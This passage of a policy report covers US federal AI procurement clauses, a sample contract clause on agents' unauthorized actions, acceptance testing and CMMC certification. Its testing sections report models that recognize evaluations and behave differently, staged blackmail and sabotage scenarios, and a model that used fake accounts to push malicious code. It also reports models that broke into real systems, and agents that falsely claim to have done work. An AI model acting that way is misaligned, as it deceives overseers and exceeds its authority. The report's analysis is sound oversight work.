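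He also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A single bad answer therefore doesn't end a contract. The Department of Energy specifies that it will send a written notice and give the contractor a period to fix the problem. If the contractor doesn't fix it, the department may withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure in performance reviews or terminate the contract. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes M-26-04 as relatively limited, since it bans no particular model and mostly requires vendors to supply information.

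The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the department's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose which documents to demand. The second is solicitation text telling vendors what to submit, and the third is text for the contract's statement of work. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. Tenaglia also acknowledges that a contractor further from the original developer will have less information to give, so an integrator can probably satisfy the guidance with less information than a lab could.

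M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. By law, that category covers classified networks, weapons and the command of forces, but not routine business such as unclassified payroll. A Pentagon chatbot that answers questions about travel expenses must therefore be truthful under M-26-04, but the copy of Claude that proposed targets in Maven was exempt. The objectivity criterion in the January strategy partly fills this gap, though it affects only which model the Pentagon buys. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for the criterion (McCarter & English, *Flag On The Field*, 2026).

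An agency could partly enforce "truthful." An official can ask the model for a missile's published range and check the answer, or give it two contradictory reports and see whether its answer mentions the contradiction. But neither Trump nor Vought set an acceptable error rate, so it is unclear whether one wrong answer in a hundred is a violation. "Truthful" also doesn't distinguish mistakes from deception, since getting the range wrong and citing a search that was never run are both untruthful. An alignment clause would need to treat them separately, because a lab can make mistakes rarer but cannot rule them out, while a buyer could reasonably ask for invented searches to be close to zero.

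"Neutral" is much harder to enforce. Trump's order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments *intentionally*, and a model's answers are poor evidence of what its developers intended. The Department of Energy mostly avoids that problem by prohibiting "systematic" favoritism and asking for prompt-pair tests where feasible. A tester might ask for a speech supporting a Republican senator's border bill, then request the same speech for a Democrat, and compare the length, tone and rate of refusal. The parties can count these differences, but the test measures symmetry, and an accurate model should not treat two claims alike when one of them is false. The department's clause protects "any" viewpoint, which, read literally, includes the belief that the moon landings were staged. A model that corrected a user on that point would meet the clause's truth-seeking requirement but violate its neutrality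 requirement.

Presumably no official would enforce it that way, but the official would then be choosing which viewpoints count. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" in another federal clause, which she told FedScoop "could mean very different things to different people" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). When a vague duty comes with a right to terminate, the buyer can enforce it at will. A contract that merely required an "aligned" model would have the same fault.

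These rules show that a procurement contract can address how a model behaves. Agencies already ask vendors for standing instructions, red-team results and evaluation methods, and tie payment to the answers. Much of the Energy clause would still make sense if a drafter replaced "bias" with "unauthorized action." The Pentagon's new templates include a place where officials can request such evidence.

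### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written the most heavily negotiated AI clause so far, GSAR 552.239-7001. It took effect on October 19, 2026, as a deviation from the agency's own acquisition regulation, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause mainly protects government data, but it also covers model behavior. It would also apply when a military office orders AI through a GSA contract.

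According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government is buying an LLM, chatbot, agent or similar tool and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not apply if the contractor uses AI only on its own internal systems. The clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

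The contractor must also put the clause in subcontracts for designing, developing, deploying or operating the AI, but GSA defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia had asked for this, arguing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The argument is sensible for data protection, since a developer that never receives government data can't leak it. But if a drafter copied GSA's flow-down into an alignment clause, the clause could miss a lab that trains a model, licenses it to an integrator and never sees a government prompt, even though the lab's training largely determines whether the model deceives people.

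The Department of Energy required contractors to pass its clause down to subcontractors at every tier. For commercial suppliers, that requirement is hard to reconcile with the revised FAR's fixed list of flow-down clauses.

Contractors objected to answering for other companies' models. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's "probabilistic" system (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, added that such contractors generally cannot guarantee that a model is neutral. The objection is reasonable against a duty to guarantee outcomes, but much weaker against a duty to disclose, because an integrator can still ask the lab for test results and pass them on.

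GSA's position on refusals changed most between drafts. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), paired its ban on policy-based refusals with a license for "any lawful Government purpose", but added that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Under that exception, a lab that enforced its policy with a separate filter would have had to switch the filter off, while a lab that had trained the same refusal into the model could have argued that it had nothing to change. The ban might also have covered refusals that the government would want, since training an agent never to widen its own access is arguably a discretionary policy too.

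GSA removed both terms in its June draft (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in the contract. Will's account of the final text does not mention a revived ban. GSA dropped its version of the any-lawful-use term in the same months that Hegseth had told the Pentagon to adopt one everywhere.

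The duty to be truthful changed twice. In March a contractor had to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that the system followed the unbiased AI principles. In June GSA deleted "make commercial efforts to", leaving an outcome duty that no supplier could be sure of meeting. The final version replaced this with a process duty to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity. That sentence is also carelessly drafted, because it continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty", which grammatically applies to the contractor rather than the model.

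GSA also cut the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Tillipman welcomed the cut and told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the result a better balance but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still read the remaining words broadly.

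In return for the softer duty, GSA took a stronger right to suspend a model. In June it could suspend one until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed performance problems. Now it can suspend use "at any time", and it may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Because GSA doesn't have to prove a breach before suspending a model, the vagueness of the supplier's duties matters less. If GSA terminates for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

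The most useful term for alignment may be the one that gives the contractor seven days to report a material change that substantially weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" or makes its answers less truthful. A lab that loosened its agent's restraints in an update would have to tell the government. But if the lab learns that a model has been deceiving users since delivery, this term requires no report, because the model hasn't changed. The 72-hour rule might not apply either, because a model can deceive people even if its developer made reasonable efforts.

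### Agents that obey the law

Some legal scholars would give AI agents in government the broader duty of obeying the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users and willing to commit crimes for them. An official who wants to search opponents' tax records illegally currently needs staff to do it, and some of them will refuse, stall or tell a journalist, whereas a perfectly obedient AI agent would run the search.

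Earlier scholars had mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law came to treat corporations as capable of having duties.

The Pentagon would struggle to object to a contract term requiring AI agents to decline unlawful tasks, because it says it wants to use AI for lawful purposes. Even GSA's abandoned ban on refusals covered only those based on a supplier's discretionary policies, and a refusal to commit a crime hardly depends on such a policy.

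The most serious objection is about who interprets the law. If the agent defers to the Pentagon's lawyers, the duty offers little protection when their reading is the problem, as it might be with mass surveillance. If the agent relies on its own reading, the lab that trained it has some influence over which military orders it carries out, which is close to the veto that Hegseth said no vendor would have. The drafter could limit the duty to clear violations, much as American soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. An agent under that rule would refuse to falsify evidence for a court but would follow official guidance on a disputed surveillance statute. That seems workable, though it would leave out many of the cases that critics of the any-lawful-use term care about.

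Legality also depends on facts that an agent may not have. The legality of a search can depend on a warrant, and the agent may have only the user's word that a judge signed it. An enemy could also plant false information that makes a lawful operation look like a crime.

Finally, much misalignment is legal. An agent that cancels the wrong fuel order, or skims a report and claims to have read it, has probably broken no criminal law. Adding a duty to follow the law would improve an alignment clause, but the clause would still have to cover ordinary unauthorized actions.

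### A clause on unauthorized actions

The Department of Energy's clause treats AI outputs as "advisory only", which doesn't fit an agent that places orders and changes files. A first attempt at a clause for such an agent might read:

> The Contractor shall ensure that the AI agent remains aligned with the intent of its users and takes no unauthorized actions.

Suppose a logistics officer tells an agent to get fuel to a northern depot by Friday, and the agent does so by canceling another unit's delivery in an ordering system it can access. The officer says nobody authorized the cancellation. The contractor replies that the officer intended the fuel to arrive by Friday, and that the Pentagon had given the agent access to the ordering system. The clause supports both arguments. It also doesn't establish whether the lab or the integrator is responsible, or what happens next.

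A revised version, which both the developer and the integrator would sign, could combine all five kinds of promise:

> (a) For each deployment, the Government will list the systems the agent may use and the actions it may take in each. Any other action, including one the agent has the technical access to take, is unauthorized unless an authorized user approves it in advance.
>
> (b) The agent shall not take an unauthorized action, change its own permissions, use another program or person to do what it may not do itself, alter its log, or claim to have done work that it did not do.
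>
> (c) The integrator shall keep a log that the agent cannot change, and shall give the developer the entries it needs to investigate a suspected violation of (b).
>
> (d) Before each new version enters use, the developer shall run the tests in Attachment 1 and give the Government the full results. The developer shall not release a version that violates (b) in more than [number] of [number] runs, or in any run marked critical.
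>
> (e) With each version, the developer warrants that it has listed every violation of (b) that its staff know of, in that version or the one before.
>
> (f) After a violation of (b), the developer and the integrator shall identify the cause and propose a correction within ten days. The Government may suspend the function in the meantime. The developer or the integrator is in breach of contract for the violation if its own failure to perform (c), (d) or (e) contributed to the violation, or if it fails to make the agreed correction.

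The fuel case is now easier to decide. Canceling another unit's delivery was not on the list and nobody approved it, so it was unauthorized, whatever the officer meant by "by Friday". The log records who did what, and the developer can't use the agent's access as a defense.

The new text depends heavily on the government's list. An official in a hurry might write "all logistics systems, all actions", and then almost nothing would be unauthorized. If the list is too short, the agent would constantly have to stop for approval. An agent can also do harm within its authority, for example by sending fuel to the wrong depot through a system it is allowed to use.

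Paragraph (b) covers only one kind of deception, reporting work the agent did not do. An agent could describe a risky action misleadingly, get the user's approval, and still comply with the wording. The drafter could require approval requests to be accurate and complete, but someone would then have to judge what counts as complete.

On a classified network, the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read the log. The warranty in (e) covers only what the staff know, so it is about as useful as the tests in Attachment 1, which still need to be written.

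The largest concession to suppliers is in (f). If the developer and the integrator did all the work they promised, neither is in breach the first time the agent does something disastrous. A supplier is much more likely to sign on those terms than to guarantee that an agent will never misbehave. A buyer who wants stronger protection could name a few actions, such as disabling a safety system, that count as a breach the first time, but should expect a higher price.

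## Testing whether a model meets the requirement

Under paragraph (d) of the sample clause, a new version of the agent can enter use only after the developer has run "the tests in Attachment 1". Contracting officials call this an acceptance test, which a product must pass before the buyer takes it. Whoever writes the attachment has to decide what the agent will do in each run, what counts as a violation, how many runs are enough and who scores them.

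The Pentagon has skipped this step on simpler products. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft an OT agreement worth $22 billion to develop augmented-reality headsets. Four years later, officials still had not defined the minimum level of user acceptance (Toh and Gledhill, 2025, *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*). The Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use. Problems with an AI agent can be harder to notice than a headset that hurts, because the user may never learn that the agent lied about checking a file.

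### What the test would measure

For the logistics agent, testers could build a copy of the ordering system, fill it with invented data and give the agent a few hundred tasks. Most would be routine. In others, the easiest way to finish would break a rule, as when fuel can reach the northern depot by Friday only if the agent cancels another unit's delivery. The testers would compare the log with the list of authorized actions, and the agent's report with the log. They would also count the tasks the agent declined or handed back without good reason, because an agent can avoid unauthorized actions by doing nothing.

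AI models are harder to test than radios or firewalls. Engineers can use physics to infer how a radio will perform between measurements. If it works at minus 20 degrees and at 40, it almost certainly works at 10. A firewall is harder to test than a radio because attackers look for cases the testers missed, but it applies written rules that an engineer can read. Nobody can yet read a model's rules from its weights. A model may also respond differently when given the same request twice, and one that behaves well on two tasks may not behave well on a third that seems to a person to lie between them.

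### How many clean runs are enough

Let *p* be the chance that the agent commits a violation in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean runs. If the agent commits one violation during testing, they need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

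An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests would still commit many violations in a large organization. If three million military and civilian staff each made ten requests a day, the agent would handle 30 million requests and commit 3,000 violations daily. Most might be trivial, such as falsely claiming to have read a footnote. To show that the agent would average less than one violation a day, testers would need about 90 million runs without a violation.

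Suppliers can also fairly object to such tests. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times better than this contract requires, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 30,000 runs. If the contract allows no violations in the test, a lab whose model has one will reasonably ask to repeat it. But a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time, and about an even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts. The lab should therefore have to report every attempt, and the testers should pool the results.

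All of this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 300 times, they have 30,000 runs but perhaps little more information than 100 runs would give. The best source of realistic tasks is the Pentagon's record of what its staff ask for, which the lab usually can't see. Testers also need staged temptations, because dangerous situations may be too rare to turn up in a sample of ordinary work. They should report the two results separately, because multiplying the failure rate on staged temptations by the number of daily requests would give an alarming but meaningless estimate of daily failures.

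People can't read 30,000 long transcripts, so another model would probably do most of the scoring. If that model misses one violation in five, finding none in 30,000 runs supports an upper limit on the violation rate of only about 1 in 8,000.

### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers had to program that behavior, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the testers' 3/*n* limit applies to its failure rate in tests, and its failure rate in actual use may be far higher.

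*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, later compared two newer Claude models, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 brought up testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so an inspector who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

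Inspectors might instead examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this approach. In all six models studied, a simple classifier that read this activity could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But distinguishing the two kinds of prompt is easier than establishing whether a model took a particular conversation for a test.

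Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) whenever it took a prompt for a test, while leaving the subject out of its reasoning. They used the sign to check methods that try to detect this judgment from the model's internal activity. When the researchers identified the model by the fictional name used in its training, it printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 0.2% or fewer of the tasks in two sets that test agents for misconduct. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted the sign consistently better than chance.

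This result comes from one mid-sized model with an artificial habit, and a lab with full access to its own model may do better. Still, a contract shouldn't treat an internal scan that finds no test awareness as proof that the model had none.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which strengthening or weakening this awareness changed how safely models behaved, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post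 criticizes Anthropic for reporting little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

Without that information, a good score could reflect either better training or the model's awareness that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about which explains newer models' better behavior in one institute test. Both organizations found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

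A model's belief that it is in a test or simulation can also make it behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A military agent trained largely in simulated exercises could make the same mistake in a real operation, so testers shouldn't assume that it behaves better in tests than in real use.

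A contract could require the lab to report how often the model recognizes the acceptance tests and how its behavior changes when it does. Testers could also replay old requests from the Pentagon's logs in the copied system and compare the results with the agent's original actions. A large difference would suggest that the test results don't carry over to real use.

### Training that improves only the score

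Labs can also produce a misleading score, even with good intentions, by training the model on tasks like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured this on Claude Sonnet 4, using staged scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. An acceptance test built from the same kind of temptation would have made the training look very successful. Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it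 makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Training data that looked much less like the test worked better. The team trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. With about one twenty-eighth as much text, the model did as well on the staged temptations and better on a broader alignment assessment. This is encouraging for an alignment requirement, since labs evidently can train for good behavior that carries over to new situations. But a buyer couldn't have determined from the acceptance score alone which kind of training the lab had used.

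A drafter could require the developer to disclose whether it trained the model on tasks resembling the acceptance tests. The government should also withhold some test scenarios from the developer, run them on its own systems and retire them after use. Paragraph (d) is weak on this point because a developer that runs all of Attachment 1 itself has seen every test.

### What an outside review found

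Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an unusually detailed case that its own models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The case depends on a chain of claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that their known faults do little expected harm, and that severe and pervasive hidden faults are very unlikely. The weaknesses Anthropic lists in this case include undetected evaluation awareness and the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as the models grow.

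METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

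A buyer should take that doubt seriously, because a method that would miss a problem provides little evidence that the problem is absent. If a model is safe mostly because its capabilities are limited, its safety record is a poor guide to how safe a more capable successor will be. Ruling out catastrophe also isn't enough for a procurement contract, since an agent incapable of causing one could still falsify maintenance records every week.

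Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but a defense contract shouldn't depend on the supplier's restraint. The supplier could reasonably remove trade secrets from a public version, but it shouldn't be able to edit what the evaluator tells the government.

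### Changes after acceptance

An acceptance test result applies to one version of a model in one setup. Military users will change both, and some small changes greatly affect the result.

In July 2025, xAI's model Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf attributes this behavior to a change in Grok's standing instructions. Kutasov and colleagues found that in a staged sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Integrators like to give products their own names, so a contractor could weaken a model's good behavior by rebranding it.

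New tools can have a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat, was enough for chatbots but not for agents that use tools. A model that passed its tests as a drafting assistant would therefore need new tests before being given tools to place orders.

Fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) changes the model's weights, so the lab's earlier results apply to a different model. Khlaaf also warns that outsiders might extract military data from the answers of a model fine-tuned on it. But later training doesn't always undo good behavior. In the Anthropic experiments, the gains from training on descriptions of Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs persisted after later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

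Moving an agent to a classified network changes the documents, users and connected systems it works with, so testers would have to repeat at least part of the test there. These testers would need clearances, because lab staff without clearances can't watch the agent on that network.

A contract could set triggers like these:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or any fine-tuning | The full set, including scenarios the developer hasn't seen |
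| New standing instructions, filters or product name | Deception, refusals and a sample of ordinary tasks |
| New tool or wider permissions | Every way the agent could misuse the new access |
| New network or mission | Tasks drawn from that network or mission |
| A serious violation in use | New scenarios based on the incident |
| Six months without any of these | A fresh set of hidden scenarios |

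The Pentagon will usually know when a trigger applies. Anthropic said in sworn evidence in the California case that a model running on Pentagon systems doesn't change by itself. Where staff use a model through a commercial cloud service, the contract should bar the supplier from replacing the model version without notice.

Retesting can be fast, because a computer can repeat thousands of automated runs overnight. Writing new scenarios and investigating failures takes people longer, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release. Testers in a hurry could do 3,000 runs instead of 30,000. They would still catch a large rise in the failure rate, but could show only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

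### Who could run the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions, is the obvious candidate to test models. Toh and Gledhill distinguish operational testing from developmental testing, which finds design flaws earlier. A lab's own tests are closer to developmental testing, since the lab can't reproduce the conditions of a tired officer using the model on a classified network during an operation.

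The Pentagon cut that office in half in 2025, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop. The office now has fewer people to write military scenarios, though it might still test AI well if it hired the right specialists. A Senate version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill would also have created a testing route that relied substantially on companies to test their own products.

The Pentagon has said little about its own vetting. After it made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, DefenseScoop asked how it had checked their models beforehand. An official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices" and would assess risks during prototyping. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought the department should simply have committed to working with the companies on testing. He wanted the government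 to see the companies' results and be able to run its own tests.

Shanahan also asked whether the labs had handed over their weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. Testers can run a model without having its weights, but they can't independently examine its internal activity. Methods that rely on internal activity did poorly in Donnelly's experiment, so this limit matters less now than it may if they improve.

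In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models. The team could write common tests that no single program office has much reason to pay for. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with labs to test models for national security risks. The center could test the general model once on behalf of all agencies, and the Pentagon team could test the finished military system with its tools and permissions. Neither can force a lab to provide access unless a law or contract requires it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a bill that includes testing before deployment.

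A small government office can check a large test by rescoring a random sample of the trials. If a lab runs 30,000 trials and misreports 1% of the results, rescoring 300 gives the government about a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported result. This is the 3/*n* rule again, applied to the lab's record-keeping instead of the model. Rescoring won't reveal that the scenarios were too easy, so government staff still have to write some of their own.

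### If nobody can fully test alignment

Some people who work on these risks doubt that anyone can do this kind of testing properly yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a lab's training merely taught its models to game the benchmarks. She also worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Her doubts are justified if the contract requires proof that a model will never turn on its users, and a certificate claiming to prove this would be worse than no certificate.

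The fuel agent's contract requires much less. One verified case of the agent altering its log is enough to fail the agent, whether or not the model had detected that it was being tested. Testers can find that an integrator gave the agent too much access, or that a new version makes more false claims than the last. After a failed test, the lab's staff also know of the violation, so they have to list it under paragraph (e).

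Experience in use supplies evidence that tests can't. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. Its main disagreement is over how the model's awareness of being evaluated might have affected the alignment assessment. METR says it would have been less confident in the low risk without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. The Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little time to build up such a record before military use begins.

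A report that a model has caused no incidents is only as reliable as the search behind it. Anthropic first looked for break-ins during cybersecurity tests by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further case as severe. Searching on that scale is evidently possible, but the company found the fourth incident while preparing to share records with an outsider, which is a good reason to write outside access into the contract.

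The Pentagon can also use incomplete evidence to decide how much authority to give an agent. After 3,000 clean runs, it might let the logistics agent read stock levels and draft orders for an officer to approve. It could wait for a larger test and several months of logs before letting the agent place small orders alone. Even then, it could allow only a person to cancel another unit's fuel.

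## How cybersecurity certification of defense suppliers developed

For a decade the Pentagon has been trying to find out whether its suppliers protect their computers as their contracts require. Progress has been slow, even though an assessor can check much of this directly, for example by seeing whether a laptop requires a second login code. The resulting program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is the closest precedent for certifying AI suppliers. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments routine.

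### Taking the contractor's word

CMMC covers two kinds of unclassified information. Federal Contract Information is material produced under a contract that the government doesn't intend to publish, such as a delivery schedule. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy limits how people may handle it. Technical drawings of an aircraft part are a typical example. A spy who collects enough of them can learn a lot about the aircraft without breaking into a classified network.

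The Pentagon began working with selected contractors to protect such data in 2007, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2016, the government set 15 basic security requirements for every contractor with Federal Contract Information, and the Pentagon set 110 for contractors with CUI. The 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and range from staff training to two-factor login. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 made them a contractual duty, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply.

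These are process duties, so a contractor that suffers a break-in has not necessarily broken its contract.

For the next eight years, the government mostly let contractors report on their own security, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. This penalized honest firms. A company that spent money on security had higher costs than a competitor that signed the same clause and did nothing, and the official comparing their bids couldn't tell which one had done the work.

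In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited contractors' networks and found that the contractors did not consistently implement the required controls. Some lacked basic security measures such as multifactor authentication or strong passwords. Because signing the clause was poor evidence of compliance, the Pentagon started CMMC.

### Scores, certificates and a retreat

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework for its suppliers' cybersecurity. While officials built the certification program, they issued an interim rule that took effect on November 30, 2020. It required contractors with controlled unclassified information (CUI) to score themselves against the 110 requirements and post the result in a Pentagon database.

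The scoring starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203. The score improved on a bare signature because it was a specific claim that an inspector could later check. But contractors still scored themselves, and they needed only to have a score, however low. According to CSIS, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of the NIST standard.

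The first version of CMMC had five levels, added the Pentagon's own practices to NIST's list, and required outside certification even for firms that handled only the least sensitive information. Companies complained about its complexity and, above all, the price of the assessments. Small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, were especially worried.

In November 2021 the Pentagon gave way and announced CMMC 2.0, which cut the number of levels to three, dropped the Pentagon-specific practices and removed many of the outside assessments. It also said it would suspend the pilot of the first version and begin writing new rules. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, implementation then stayed largely on hold through much of 2024.

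The simplification was reasonable, since a firm that holds only delivery schedules has little need for an auditor. The delay was harder to justify, because for nearly four years after the simplification, the Pentagon relied mainly on self-scoring, whose weaknesses had prompted the program. In October 2024 the Pentagon finalized the regulation that defines the program, but contracting officers also needed a DFARS rule to put CMMC requirements into contracts, and that rule did not take effect until November 10, 2025.

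### How a supplier gets certified

The program office that needs the product chooses a CMMC level according to the sensitivity of the information involved. The contracting officer states that level in the solicitation, and a bidder must have the right status by the time of the award. In its December 2023 proposal for the program, the Pentagon estimated how many firms would fall into each group:

| Level | Information handled | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often | Estimated firms |
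|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal Contract Information | 15 | The supplier, every year | 139,000 |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI unrelated to defense | 110 | The supplier, every three years | 4,000 |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside assessor, every three years | 77,000 |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers | The Pentagon's own assessment center, every three years | 1,500 |

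Under the full program, a machine shop with 40 employees would need a Level 2 certificate to make pump housings from drawings that count as defense-related CUI.

The shop first works out where the drawings go. They arrive by email, sit on two engineers' laptops and end up on the computer that runs the milling machine. The owner may put these systems on a separate network so that the assessors don't have to examine the payroll system. The shop then writes a security plan that explains how it meets each requirement.

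Next it scores itself. It has no multifactor authentication, never scans its computers for known vulnerabilities, and lets staff plug in any USB stick. It loses five points for each of these. It also misses twelve one-point requirements, such as locking an account after repeated wrong passwords. Its score is 110 − 15 − 12 = 83.

A supplier needs a score of 110 for full status but can get conditional status with 88 if its remaining gaps are minor, which with few exceptions means worth one point each. The shop therefore has to close its three five-point gaps before the assessment. A competitor that lacked only multifactor authentication would score 105 and still fail, which is sensible because good paperwork doesn't make up for a missing safeguard.

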